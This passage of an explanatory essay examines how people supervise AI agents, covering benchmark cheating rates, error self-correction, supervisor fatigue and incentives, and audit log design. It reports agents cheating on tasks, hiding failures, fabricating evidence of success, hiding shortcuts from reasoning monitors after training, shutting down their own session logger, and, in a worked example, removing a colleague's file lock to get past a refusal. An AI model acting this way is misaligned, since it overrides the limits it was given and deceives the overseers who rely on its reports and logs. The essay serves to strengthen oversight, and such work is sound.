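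The best public figures for the newest models are about cheating in general. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the AI security startup Gray Swan in December 2026, includes a benchmark that measures the share of runs in which each of 20 models cheated to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios.

| Model | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
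| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The worst of these models cheated almost 80 times as often as the best, and cheating rates for three models from the same company ranged from 8.0% to 62.8%. Experience with one model therefore doesn't reliably predict how another will behave, even if both come from the same developer. The low scores show that more capable agents don't inevitably cheat often.

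These rates don't measure concealment, because an agent that cheats and says so in its summary still counts as cheating, while one that honestly attempts a task and then misreports a failed step might not. Cheating and concealment can occur together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an agent that had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without filing a report.

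### Why written reasoning can't replace a report

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and a supervisor could read this instead of relying on the summary. The reasoning often contains what the summary omits, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's concerns about the rules. AISI's monitor reads the reasoning along with the actions.

But the model writes its reasoning while working on the task, not as a report to the supervisor. The reasoning includes false starts and abandoned plans, and it doesn't separate the errors that the supervisor should know about from the many that don't matter. It can also be incomplete. Kraishan cites earlier research in which reasoning models only sometimes acknowledged the hints that had influenced their answers. If an error is missing from the reasoning, the agent may never have noticed it, or may have noticed it and not written about it.

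Training can make a model's written reasoning a less complete account of what it does. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes a small training run, not part of any production model, in which a penalty for shortcuts (ways of getting a high score without properly doing the task) also reached the model's written reasoning. According to the main results, quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the language of shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, but signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

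Someone who relied on reading the reasoning would have concluded that the problem had shrunk by more than half, when it was growing. If the 26% increase applies to shortcuts as a whole, unmentioned shortcuts became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

Google compared this with a similar run in which the training process no longer had access to the reasoning. The model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before, which supports the view that the penalty caused the drop in mentions. Google measured that drop in only one small run, so it may be larger or smaller in other models. Even at the end of that run, the model still mentioned nearly two thirds of its shortcuts, so someone reading its reasoning would have caught most of them.

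Training could also affect the reports themselves. Guo and colleagues suspect that agents hide failures partly because their training rewards answers that look helpful and complete. If users give lower ratings to summaries that admit mistakes, and a developer trains an agent on those ratings, the agent could learn to admit fewer mistakes without making fewer.

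## How people supervise agents that rarely fail visibly

Suppose an agent has tidied the shared folder every week for a year, and the team leader last found a misplaced file in the spring. The team leader still opens the folder every Friday, but the check now takes two minutes instead of twenty. People find it hard to keep looking closely for something that almost never appears. After a year without sorting the folder by hand, the team leader may also have forgotten what a wrong arrangement looks like. And because careful checks hardly ever find anything, the team leader gains little from doing them.

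Supervisors' attention, skill and incentive to check often decline together, but restoring one does not restore the others. A rested supervisor may lack the knowledge to recognise an error, and an expert may decide looking for one isn't worth the time. Most of the evidence comes from studies of older automation or of AI that gives advice, and much less comes from studies of agents.

### Attention when there is little to catch

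Bainbridge's half-hour limit on effective monitoring came from experiments in which very little happened. People who supervise agents have a somewhat different problem, because agents produce a lot of text and many requests, nearly all of them routine. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, by Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi, describes "approval fatigue", in which users who approve request after request stop looking closely at what they approve.

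Direct evidence of how people supervise agents comes mostly from developers' own accounts. Mitchell and colleagues report that developers interviewed by Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts save attention, but developers who rely on them miss departures from the plan and security flaws that the tests don't cover. The interviews indicate where developers stop checking, but don't measure how many errors they miss as a result.

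Attention can be studied more closely in partly automated cars, because the driver has to watch a system that usually steers correctly. Even there, *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) described earlier findings as mixed. Some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more often with the system on, while others did not.

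Human-factors researchers have also tested a broader claim, that people cope worse with a machine's failures the more the machine does for them. In *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014) combined data from 18 experiments. They ranked the automation in each experiment by its degree, which rises as a machine goes from gathering information to analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. With a higher degree of automation, people performed better and had less work while the machine functioned properly, but when it failed, they performed worse and knew less about the state of the system. These losses were most likely once the machine chose actions as well as analysing information, and an agent chooses actions at nearly every step.

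Jamieson and Skraaning looked for the same trade-off in realistic control-room work and did not find it. In a reply to Kaber, they accept that Onnasch and colleagues selected their studies by reasonable criteria, but they doubt that anyone can use data from those studies to predict performance in a complex plant. They think complex systems differ in kind from simple ones, so researchers should derive design principles from observing complex work.

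Both results could be right. A control-room operator has years of training, written procedures and colleagues watching the same plant, and any of these might preserve awareness that a participant in a short experiment would lose. A study with real operators may also have too few participants to detect a moderate effect, so failing to find the trade-off is weaker evidence against it than finding the opposite would be.

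The team leader has no crew and no procedure for checking the agent, and in that respect is like the experimental participants. But the work is open-ended, and Jamieson and Skraaning's doubts about prediction apply to it at least as strongly. The 18 experiments give good reason to expect that people who supervise agents will lose some awareness, but they are a poor basis for estimating how much.

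### Practice and knowledge of the task

A supervisor also needs to know what a good result looks like, and people learn much of this by doing the work. Mitchell and colleagues cite studies reporting weaker critical thinking, fading skills and poorer recognition of abnormalities among people who use AI or other automation for long periods. In one of these studies, people who wrote essays with a language model had less connectivity between brain regions. Mitchell and colleagues call this initial evidence, and a difference in brain activity while writing an essay does not by itself show a lasting loss of the ability to judge one.

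People who learn a task with AI may never acquire the skill themselves. Experts have a related difficulty just outside their own field. For instance, an experienced developer who uses an agent to write in an unfamiliar programming language knows how to review code in general but not which mistakes are common in that language.

Self-correction gives supervisors less practice at diagnosing errors, an effect that these studies don't measure. If an agent corrects nine of its ten errors, its supervisor gets a tenth of the practice. The remaining errors are also unlikely to be representative. The agents that Hu and colleagues tested mostly corrected slips, not planning errors, so a supervisor would see few easy errors to learn from before meeting a hard one.

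People also lose knowledge of their particular workplace. When the team leader sorted the folder by hand and found a locked spreadsheet, they made a phone call and learned that the accounts department locks files during an audit. If an agent finds its own way past the lock, the team leader has no reason to call. A year later, they may check an unlocked spreadsheet carefully and see nothing wrong with it.

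Regular practice is the obvious remedy. In a discussion summarised in Wharton's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better*, Prasanna Tambe, who co-directs the business school's research on people and AI, suggested taking AI away from time to time to keep human skills sharp. This takes up some of the time the agent was supposed to save. Sorting one month of files by hand each year would probably be enough for the team leader to find out about the auditors.

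### The price of a careful check

Even an alert and skilled supervisor needs an incentive to check. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this incentive becomes more expensive to provide as AI improves, a problem they call the human-AI contracting paradox. They consider a firm that wants a worker to inspect an AI system's output but cannot observe the worker's effort.

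A simplified version shows where the cost comes from. Suppose a check costs the reviewer *c* in time and effort and always finds an error if there is one, and that each output contains an error with probability *p*. If the firm pays a reward *R* for each caught error, a check earns the reviewer *pR* on average. The reviewer will check only if *pR* is at least *c*, so

*R* ≥ *c*/*p*

Now suppose the firm can see only whether the finished work is correct, and pays *R* whenever it is. A reviewer who checks always gets *R*, at a cost of *c*. One who doesn't check gets *R* with probability 1 − *p*, at no cost. Checking is again worthwhile for the reviewer only if *R* is at least *c*/*p*, but this time the firm has to pay *R* for nearly every output.

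| Chance of an error, *p* | Smallest reward that makes checking worthwhile | Average pay per output if the firm rewards caught errors | Average pay per output if the firm rewards correct work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10*c* | *c* | 10*c* |
| 1% | 100*c* | *c* | 100*c* |
| 0.1% | 1,000*c* | *c* | 1,000*c* |

If the firm rewards reviewers only for catching errors, it pays 1,000*c* just once in a thousand outputs. But most people would not want to depend on a large bonus that arrives so rarely. The firm also has to confirm that each reported error was real, and reviewers have a strong motive to report trivial ones. Rewarding correct work avoids these problems but becomes extremely expensive.

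Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, treat Bastani and Cachon's result as a special case of a more general theorem. If pay depends linearly on the accuracy of the submitted work, it has to grow at least in proportion to 1/*p* to sustain any given level of effort. They also proved that under any other way of tying pay to accuracy, the necessary pay still grows without limit as errors disappear, though their lower bound on it rises much more slowly. For a risk-neutral reviewer, that bound triples as *p* falls from 10% to 0.1%, while 1/*p* grows a hundredfold. Payments in their model cannot be negative, so the firm can't solve the problem by fining reviewers for missed errors.

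For an agent, *p* is the chance that a finished run contains an uncorrected error, so better self-correction lowers *p* even if the agent makes as many errors as before. If the agent that makes an error in 2% of its steps over a 100-step run improves its recovery rate from 0.9 to 0.99, the share of failed runs drops from 18% to about 2%, and the smallest sufficient reward rises from about 5.5*c* to about 50*c*. The supervisor then has much less reason to open the runs, even though they contain just as much to learn from.

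#### When not checking is sensible

Checking less can be reasonable. At an error rate of one in a thousand, checks that each take $5 of the team leader's time cost $5,000 per error found. That is far too much to spend on catching a misfiled invoice, but worth spending to avoid losing the only copy of somebody's research. As its agents improve, a firm should therefore check routine work less often and focus the remaining checks on the actions that could do the most damage.

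This calculation includes only one benefit of a check, the chance of catching an error. Checks also help the supervisor estimate *p*. A supervisor who never checks has no good way to know whether *p* is still one in a thousand after a change of model or file server. *Counting the Bandages* (2026), a paper on measuring the time that AI saves, notes that the error rate "is not printed on the model". Someone has to estimate it by auditing work, including work that looks fine.

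A supervisor who responds sensibly to their beliefs can still check too little if they misjudge the error rate. Suppose checking is worthwhile whenever more than 1% of outputs contain an error. The true rate is 2%, but the supervisor believes it is a third of that and so doesn't check at all. *Counting the Bandages* proves more generally that a lower believed error rate leads to less checking. It adds that a firm that measures only time saved will count this over-trust as a benefit, since work goes faster without checks.

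Qi and Wang (2026), in *The Scaling Paradox in Human-AI Collaboration*, model workers who divide limited effort between projects. If workers judge the AI accurately, a better AI always improves the joint results, because workers can safely spend less effort on each project and complete more of them. If they overrate the AI, they withdraw too much effort, and over some range of AI quality, improving the AI makes the joint results worse. In this model, reliability does harm only when workers misjudge it, but an agent that hides its corrected errors makes its reliability harder to judge.

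#### Evidence from recruiters, fact-checkers and radiologists

These are theories, and the relevant experiments concern AI that gives advice. In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua describes a field experiment in which 181 professional recruiters reviewed nearly 8,000 résumés with AI help. Recruiters put in less effort when the AI was better. According to Harvard D3, a research institute that summarised the work, those with lower-quality AI were less inclined to select its recommended candidate automatically. Dell'Acqua attributes this to incentives, since recruiters gain less from reading a résumé when the recommendation is better, but fading attention might produce the same behaviour.

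People can also rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, found that people checking facts made less effort when the AI was confident, yet still gave its predictions too little weight. Wharton describes a study of hundreds of radiologists in which those with an AI tool did about as well on average as those without it, although the AI alone outperformed roughly three quarters of the radiologists.

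*Counting the Bandages* discusses an experiment that gave consultants a task that looked ordinary but that the AI handled badly. Consultants with the AI finished faster than the control group but were wrong more often. They may have trusted the AI too much, or they may have judged its reliability correctly but not cared enough about the experiment's result to check its work. Telling participants the AI's error rate, or varying what they stood to lose, could separate these explanations. Nobody yet knows how much of the decline in checking comes from incentives alone, and almost no one has studied the question for agents.

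#### What a firm can do about it

According to Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, a firm in Bastani and Cachon's setting might rationally limit its use of AI, rely on AI entirely and accept occasional failures, or prefer a less reliable system because it keeps people engaged. Bainbridge had rejected a similar idea for industrial plants.

A more attractive option is AI that is predictably good at some tasks and bad at others, so that people know where to look for errors. Predictability may matter more than a small difference in accuracy. Wang and colleagues cite a comparison of two systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of the first system's work and 29.6% of the second's. A plausible reason is that the second system's errors were easier to anticipate.

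Yin and colleagues propose that the firm plant errors in a small share *ρ* of outputs, where it already knows the right answers, and pay reviewers a bonus for each planted error they correct. In the simplified version, the bonus has to be at least *c*/*ρ*. If 5% of outputs contain a planted error, the minimum bonus is 20*c*, which averages *c* per output, however rarely the AI makes errors of its own. Reviewers must not be able to recognise planted errors without doing the check, so Yin and colleagues suggest reusing real mistakes that someone corrected earlier.

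Tests of the scheme suggest that it would save money. It used about 80% less of the budget than the alternatives to estimate public approval of political messages, and about 70% less to answer a question about proteins. The data were real, but the tests used an assumed formula for reviewers' effort, so they did not show how people would respond.

Planting errors is harder in agents' work than in data labels. A good agent may correct an error planted early in a run before the supervisor looks, so the firm would have to insert it into the result or the record after the agent finished. The firm could not safely delete a real file or make a real payment to plant an error, so it would need a convincing simulation for actions that change state.

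### Whether oversight degrades the overseer

Mitchell and colleagues combine the loss of attention and skill into a stronger claim, that "oversight degrades the overseer". Their argument begins with the user, who often also supervises the agent and approves its actions while trying to get their own work done. The agent produces plans, reasoning and tool calls faster than anyone can review them, so the user approves more of them on trust. Each time, they miss a chance to look for evidence and work out what is happening, which is how people maintain their judgement. They are then less able to assess the next plan and have to take more of it on trust.

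This is a position paper, and its evidence better supports a narrower claim. The studies it collects mostly show that people lose skill when they delegate work to a machine. They don't compare attentive supervisors with people who barely look. A developer who reads an agent's runs closely might well learn from them, in which case the damage comes from inattentive supervision rather than supervision itself. Still, supervisors are under enough pressure to approve runs without reading them that many probably do.

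#### Approvals as training data

The most distinctive claim in the argument is that tired supervisors can change how the agent behaves. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by how often users approve or reject their work. A tired supervisor approves a vague plan because it reads smoothly, where an alert one might question it. If the developer counts careless and careful approvals alike as signs of success, training will favour confident summaries and simple plans that are easy to skim. These make it even easier to approve work without thinking, which makes the next round of training data worse.

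This can happen without any developer intending it, whenever approval no longer depends on whether the action was right. A model might also learn to avoid only the failures its supervisors tend to notice.

Mitchell and colleagues call the loop "potential", and nobody has measured the whole loop, but there is evidence for parts of it. They cite research in which users preferred and trusted models that flattered them. In a small Google training run, a penalty for shortcuts made a model mention them less while it took more of them, which shows that training on a visible signal can improve the signal and worsen the behaviour. But Google's penalty was automatic, and a developer can limit the damage by independently checking a sample of approvals. Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for the loop directly by tracking whether an agent's writing becomes more confident or easier to skim as its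 supervisor shows signs of fatigue.

#### Planted errors, rotation and deciding first

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes planting errors, more to test supervisors than to give them bonuses. If a supervisor misses several, the organisation can give them a break, move them to other work or retrain them. The results also provide an estimate of the supervisor's detection rate, which is otherwise hard to measure. Assuming that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones, a team leader who catches 12 of 20 has a detection rate of about 60%, and 300 clean reviews rule out damage rates above roughly 1.7% instead of 1%.

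Rotation moves people between tasks, or between doing a task with AI and doing it without AI. It gives tired reviewers a change, and the unassisted work keeps their skills in use. Organisations can also split long or high-stakes runs between several supervisors.

Another remedy is to have supervisors write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. This counters anchoring, the tendency to agree with a suggestion because it came first, and it leaves a record that others can examine. Nobody could do this for all 300 steps of a run, so it suits single decisions with serious consequences, such as what to do about the locked spreadsheet. A team leader who has already written "ask accounts" is less likely to accept the agent's proposal to remove the lock.

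Mitchell and colleagues also want agents to be supervised by people who don't benefit when the work is approved, and want to drop productivity targets that penalize reviewers for checking carefully. This addresses the incentive problem without paying a bonus for each error found. They suggest watching for reviews that get faster while the approval rate stays the same, but acknowledge that this is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to evaluate performance. Reviewers who know about the monitoring could also keep each review open longer without reading any more.

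Many of these measures don't depend on the supervisor's judgement at the moment of approval, so they should keep working when that judgement is poor. For example, a scheduled break happens whether or not the supervisor feels tired. But users may resist such measures, since early research on AI advice suggests that people dislike designs that reduce their over-reliance on it.

#### Adaptation, better tools and better agents

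Mitchell and colleagues raise two objections to the idea that users will adapt to agents as they learned how far to trust search engines. The first is that a search engine returns results for the user to assess, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise as they unfold. The second is that agents are changing too quickly for habits to catch up. The first objection is stronger. Rapid change is a reason to doubt that users will adapt fully, but they may still learn a good deal about when to step in.

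Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and logs are necessary, but they think organisational remedies are still needed. A supervisor needs attention and skill to use an explanation, and the explanation can be wrong. A fluent explanation can also anchor the supervisor's judgement. No display cures the fatigue of a long session. Their position is closer to Endsley's than to Norman's in the dispute over feedback.

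Nobody has yet demonstrated agents that reliably do what people want, and current safety rules already rely on human oversight. This is the reply to a more fundamental objection, that such agents will make supervision obsolete. Training on users' preferences can't produce such agents if users prefer answers that discourage scrutiny. Much better agents are still possible, and a firm with a very reliable one would be right to check less of its routine work. But the firm would need better evidence of that reliability than a stream of easy approvals.

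### What experienced users of Claude Code do

In Anthropic's figures from February 2026 on real use of agents, experienced users of Claude Code let it run without manual approval about twice as often as beginners. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for beginners. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it.

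Anthropic's data on why users interrupt agents gives some support to its view that users shift from approving actions to actively monitoring them. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, 32% supplied missing technical context or a correction, and 17% came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, so these users were evidently following the work. Within Anthropic, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

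The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* is more sceptical, noting that experienced users grant agents more freedom but don't intervene much more often. Experienced users still leave 91% of turns uninterrupted. If they interrupt for the same mix of reasons as everyone else, they supply a correction or missing context in only about 3% of turns.

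The two rates are hard to compare because a beginner who is asked to approve every action can refuse a bad one, and so has little need to interrupt. To know whether supervision became weaker, we would need to compare the errors that beginners catch by refusing with those that experienced users catch by interrupting, and both with the errors that nobody catches. We would expect a low interruption rate if the agent is reliable and the user attentive, but also if the agent is unreliable and the user inattentive.

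Something other than experience could also explain the shift. People who reach 750 sessions may have been more trusting, or more skilled, from the start. Anthropic notes that they may attempt harder tasks, which need more human input. If their turns are longer, they have more time to interrupt each one, and the rate of interruptions per action might not have risen. Anthropic also cautions that software is unusually easy to supervise, because people can test and compare the output before releasing it. Supervisors who have to redo the work to check it may not be able to make the same shift.

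In Anthropic's data on customers who build their own agents, people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on highly complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. People therefore supervise less where errors are likely to be hardest to spot. Only 0.8% of actions appeared irreversible, which limits the harm but still amounts to about 8,000 actions in every million.

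Agents partly make up for this by stopping to ask questions. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. Asking helps when the agent recognises that it is unsure, but an agent that has mistaken a failed command for a successful one has no reason to ask.

How much the shift matters also depends on how long agents work alone. The median turn in Claude Code lasted about 45 seconds. At the 99.9th percentile, turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, before shortening somewhat. Wang and colleagues cite a study of 86 deployed agent systems in which 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate them. Long unsupervised runs were still uncommon when those data were collected.

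Beginners in the February data started out approving each action, and presumably learned some of what they later knew about the agent by doing so. An automated check has since become the default on individual and team plans. New users can now let the agent work without approving each action, as experienced users did, before they have seen the errors from which those users learned when to interrupt.

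## Logging what the agent did and corrected

If nobody approves or watches an agent's actions, the log may be the only trace of an error the agent corrected. Many logs contain too little to help. *Auditable Agents* (Nian, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes one that records an agent's call to a database but omits the query and the data that came back. An auditor can tell that the call took place but can't reconstruct it.

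### What each entry should hold

The table shows what a log needs for one step, in which the agent in the shared folder files an ordinary invoice.

| Field | Example | Problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Action and its arguments | Move invoice 0412 from the main folder to the 2025 subfolder | "Moved a file" could refer to any file |
| Observation | The file server replied "done" | An attempt looks the same as a completed move |
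| Permission relied on | The team leader's account may move files; the instruction was to sort loose files by year | Readers may mistake access for approval |
| State before and after | The file's location, access settings and a short code that changes if its contents change | Nobody can see what else changed, or reliably undo it |
| Versions | The model, harness and company file policy in use that day | Nobody can link a change in behaviour to an update |

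One missing field in a log can make a question unanswerable. Suppose a company forbids agents to remove a lock that somebody else set. If the log shows that a lock disappeared but not who set it, nobody can tell from the log whether the agent broke the rule, however many other entries there are. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that a computer can check, and call such cases undecidable.

In *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, Yue Zhao (2026) examines a September 2026 draft standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops technical standards for the internet. The draft's seven minimum fields for an agent's audit record include the requested action but not its arguments, so an entry with only these fields could show that an agent sent an email without showing to whom.

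For the permission field, *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) recommends logging the instruction that connects an action to a purpose a person approved, the outcome of any automatic policy check, and the rule that matched.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds the agent's reasoning, including plans it rejected, to the list of things to log. This could help explain a strange repair. But written reasoning can leave out what the model did, so the log should label it as the agent's own account.

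### A record of the locked spreadsheet

Separate log entries don't show which steps belong to the same repair. Nian and colleagues found that current logs rarely represent retries, fallbacks and approvals as identifiable phases. In one example, a policy check blocks an agent's email, the agent changes the content and tries again, and a person approves the second version. If the log omits the blocked attempt, an auditor can't tell whether the agent just sent an email or reworded one to get around the policy.

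A record of self-correction therefore has to group the steps and add the error, the attempted repairs, their side effects and how the agent decided the problem was solved. If the agent in the shared folder dealt with "permission denied" by unlocking the budget spreadsheet, the record might look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Versions | Model of 12 October; harness 4.1; company file policy 3 |
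| Error | Step 20: the file server refused to move the budget spreadsheet to the 2025 subfolder ("permission denied") |
| First attempt | Step 21: the agent sent the same command and the server refused again; nothing changed |
| Second attempt | Step 22: the agent removed the lock. Step 23: it moved the file |
| Permission relied on | The team leader's account may change access settings; no instruction or approval mentions locks |
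| State before | In the main folder, locked on 3 November by a colleague in accounts |
| State after | In the 2025 subfolder, unlocked, contents unchanged |
| Side effects | The lock is gone; the file is no longer where other people left it |
| Why the agent treated the problem as solved | Step 24: the file appeared in a listing of the 2025 subfolder |
| Still open | Nobody has restored the lock or told the colleague |

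The agent checked only whether the file had reached its destination, so it could not detect the damage. Although the agent never looked up the file's earlier settings, the harness saved them, including who had locked the file, so the team leader now knows whom to call.

The harness can fill in most of these entries automatically by copying the server's replies and comparing the two states. Deciding which steps belong to one repair is harder. A simple rule would open a record when the server rejects a command and close it when a later command achieves the intended result, but this would miss any repair that doesn't start with an error message. A log also needs markers for the start and end of each phase, because otherwise a retry that never happened looks the same as one the harness failed to record. Nian and colleagues consider this an open problem.

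Grouping the attempts would also make misdirected repairs easier to spot. Zhao and colleagues found that command-line coding agents repaired the wrong problem in 24% of failed runs, and that these repairs accounted for 39% of all wasted execution. Each repair looked plausible by itself, but someone who saw six of them in one record, all followed by the same error, would have good reason to doubt the agent's diagnosis.

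### Repair counts as a warning

A harness can count the errors an agent corrects, much as error-correcting memory counts the bits it repairs. Suppose the agent sorts 50 folders a month in runs of 100 steps. The file server gradually becomes less reliable, while model updates make the agent better at getting past refusals. The success formula could then give figures like these:

| | January | March | June |
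|---|---|---|---|
| Errors per run | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Share of errors the agent corrects | 90% | 95% | 97.5% |
| Corrected errors in the month | 45 | 95 | 195 |
| Runs that succeed | 90% | 90% | 90% |

About five runs fail every month, so a team leader who sees only results notices no change. But the number of repairs has more than quadrupled since January, and the agent now depends on them far more. If its recovery rate fell back to 90% in June, about a third of its runs would fail instead of a tenth.

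The count would also show the change early. If errors were independent, January's count of 45 would typically vary by about seven by chance, so 95 in March would clearly signal a real change. Real errors cluster, which makes the count noisier, but a count of 195 would still stand out.

The count of recorded errors can rise for harmless reasons, such as longer tasks or a harness that has started to record more. Dividing by the number of steps corrects for longer tasks. The count can also fall while more runs fail, for example if the company moves to a server that ignores forbidden commands without returning an error message. Supervisors should therefore read some logs when the count changes before deciding whether the agent has become worse.

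It also helps to count different forms of self-correction separately. If a log shows only a total of 41 corrections, a supervisor can't see that 40 were retries after a slow connection, which hardly matter, and one was the removal of a lock, which does. With separate counts, a supervisor could ignore retries unless they increase sharply and look at every case where the agent removed an obstacle.

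*Can AI Autonomously Build, Operate, and Use the Entire Data Stack?* (Agarwal, Amini et al., 2025) suggests measuring how long an autonomous data system takes to detect and fix a failure. But its proposed measures don't include the number of repairs, so a system that needed more and more of them would still score well if it made them quickly.

*How GUI Agents Fail* (2026), which tests agents that operate graphical interfaces, measures wrong turns, loops and recovery separately from success. An agent scores 1 if it recovers in one step, ¼ if it takes four, and 0 if it never recovers. This scoring requires a map of the steps each task needs. A benchmark can supply one, but the team leader doesn't have one for the shared folder.

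A company would still have to find out whether repair counts predict its agents' failures, as they did for server memory but not for flash drives. It could check whether its agents fail more often after months with many repairs.

### Why the agent should not write the log

If an agent writes its own log, it can leave out the same things it leaves out of its summary. Suppose the team leader wants to confirm that the agent removed no locks, but has only the agent's log, which lists 400 moves. The log would be identical if the agent had also removed a lock without recording it, so the team leader can't use it to rule that out.

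Yue Zhao proves a general version of this argument. A single trustworthy entry can show that an agent broke a rule, but confirming that it never did requires a log that would have recorded every violation. Signing the log doesn't guarantee such a record, because a signature protects only the entries in it.

An agent normally has much less control over a log that the harness writes than over one it writes itself. But most agents keep a simple log file that malicious add-ons can overwrite, according to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026). In one run that Rahman and colleagues examined, the agent shut down the process recording its session. A log is safer if only the harness can write to it and the storage prevents changes to existing entries.

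Some logs also use a hash chain, in which each entry contains a code calculated from the previous entry, so that a later edit breaks the chain and is easier to detect. The chain can't reveal an event that the harness never recorded. Yue Zhao cites a preprint in which researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into a log that a harness kept about itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, while a log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

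When an action changes something, a second record from the system that carries it out is therefore useful. The file server could keep its own list of moved files and removed locks. In an example that Yue Zhao constructed for teaching, an agent's signed log passes every check and contains three emails with attachments, but the company's mail gateway lists four from the same account. The agent's log is therefore missing an email sent from the account, but the agent may not have sent it, because people also use the account. To show whether it did, the gateway would have to record which program sent each email.

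Writing such a log need not slow the agent down much. Nian and colleagues report on a filter that checks every tool call before it runs and adds a signed entry to a hash chain. The filter added a median of 8.3 milliseconds per call, while a model typically takes 1 to 30 seconds to respond.

#### Comparing the summary with the log

Suppose the agent's summary is "I sorted all 400 files by the date in each document". The team leader, or a simple program, can check the summary against the log and the log against the summary.

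First, a reviewer should check each statement in the summary against the log to find false claims. The log contains 400 moves, but the agent opened only 370 of the files, so the summary is false for the other 30. Second, the reviewer should check that the summary includes every action that changed something, to find omissions. The log contains a 401st change, the removal of a lock, which the summary doesn't mention.

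False claims are common enough to justify comparing an agent's summary with its log. In 26% of the failed runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, the agent used fake evidence to claim success. These fabrications began around the point where the reviewers saw no further chance of recovery, so they were a response to failure and not its cause. The comparison could catch an agent that reports a test it never ran, but not one that misread the date on an invoice, because the summary and the log would contain the same mistake.

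### Traces without a way to repair

Even a perfect record of the lock's removal doesn't restore the lock. In August 2026, Shi and DiFranzo published an audit of 63 public documents, made up of 46 research papers and 17 other sources, mostly technical documentation, engineering notes and governance frameworks. They assessed how clearly each document described the parts of a harness that make an agent's actions possible, visible and correctable.

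| Function | Clear | Partial | Unclear, absent or not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use | 40 | 15 | 8 |
| Monitoring or traces | 37 | 23 | 3 |
| Placement of checkpoints | 6 | 40 | 17 |
| Independent validation | 4 | 36 | 23 |
| Recovery | 2 | 38 | 23 |
| A way to challenge an action | 1 | 28 | 34 |

A document counted as clear on recovery only if it described a way to undo, compensate for or otherwise repair an effect outside the agent. Retries did not count, because Shi and DiFranzo classify trying the same task again as reliability. If an agent emails the wrong customer, a second email may make things worse, and repair might mean retracting the first. In the shared folder case, the agent kept retrying until the spreadsheet had moved, but repair would mean restoring the lock and telling accounts. A high recovery rate therefore doesn't show that an agent repairs the damage it causes.

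Shi and DiFranzo argue that observability can become a substitute for accountability. Tools and traces are already the easiest parts of an agent to see, so more logging can look like a solution even if nobody gains the power to stop an action or have it repaired. Users then have to find and prove errors themselves, often when it is too late to intervene. People who never used the agent are worse off, like the colleague in accounts, who can't open the agent's log and may not know that an agent removed the lock. Shi and DiFranzo want each important action to have an identifier that an affected person can cite, and a named organisation that has to review the complaint.

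The argument is persuasive as a warning, but the audit can't show how often this happens. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents that described the harness in detail, so the sample isn't representative, and it covers only what is public. Many of the research papers were also about something else. The 17 other documents showed the same pattern (9 were clear about traces and none about recovery), but the group is small.

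Only one person did the main coding, and many documents fell into the partial category. The size of the contrast therefore depends heavily on where that person drew the line between clear and partial descriptions. If we count partial descriptions as well, 60 documents cover traces, 46 cover checkpoints and 40 cover recovery. The order stays the same, but the gap is much smaller.

### Volume, privacy and unread logs

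An agent that makes two errors per run and corrects 90% of them produces 1,800 corrected errors in 1,000 runs. A supervisor who spent a minute reading about each one would need 30 hours. Showing only the corrections that changed something outside the agent would shorten the list, and AI models can read some of the rest. Storing the logs also costs money. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* identifies the links that trace how information passed from one action to another as the most expensive part to record and search.

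A complete log also creates a privacy risk. It may contain personal data, the full text of a task and details of access credentials, which makes it a valuable target for attackers. It can reveal a lot about employees too. The record of the locked spreadsheet shows which colleague locked it and when. From a year of such records, a manager could see who works late and how quickly each person approves requests.

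Shi and DiFranzo recommend that an organisation limit what it logs, who can see the logs and how long it keeps them, rather than log as much as possible. They also recommend different views for different readers. The team leader might see every repair in the folder, while the colleague in accounts sees only what happened to the spreadsheet. The drawback of these limits is that an auditor may later need a field that was deleted for privacy.

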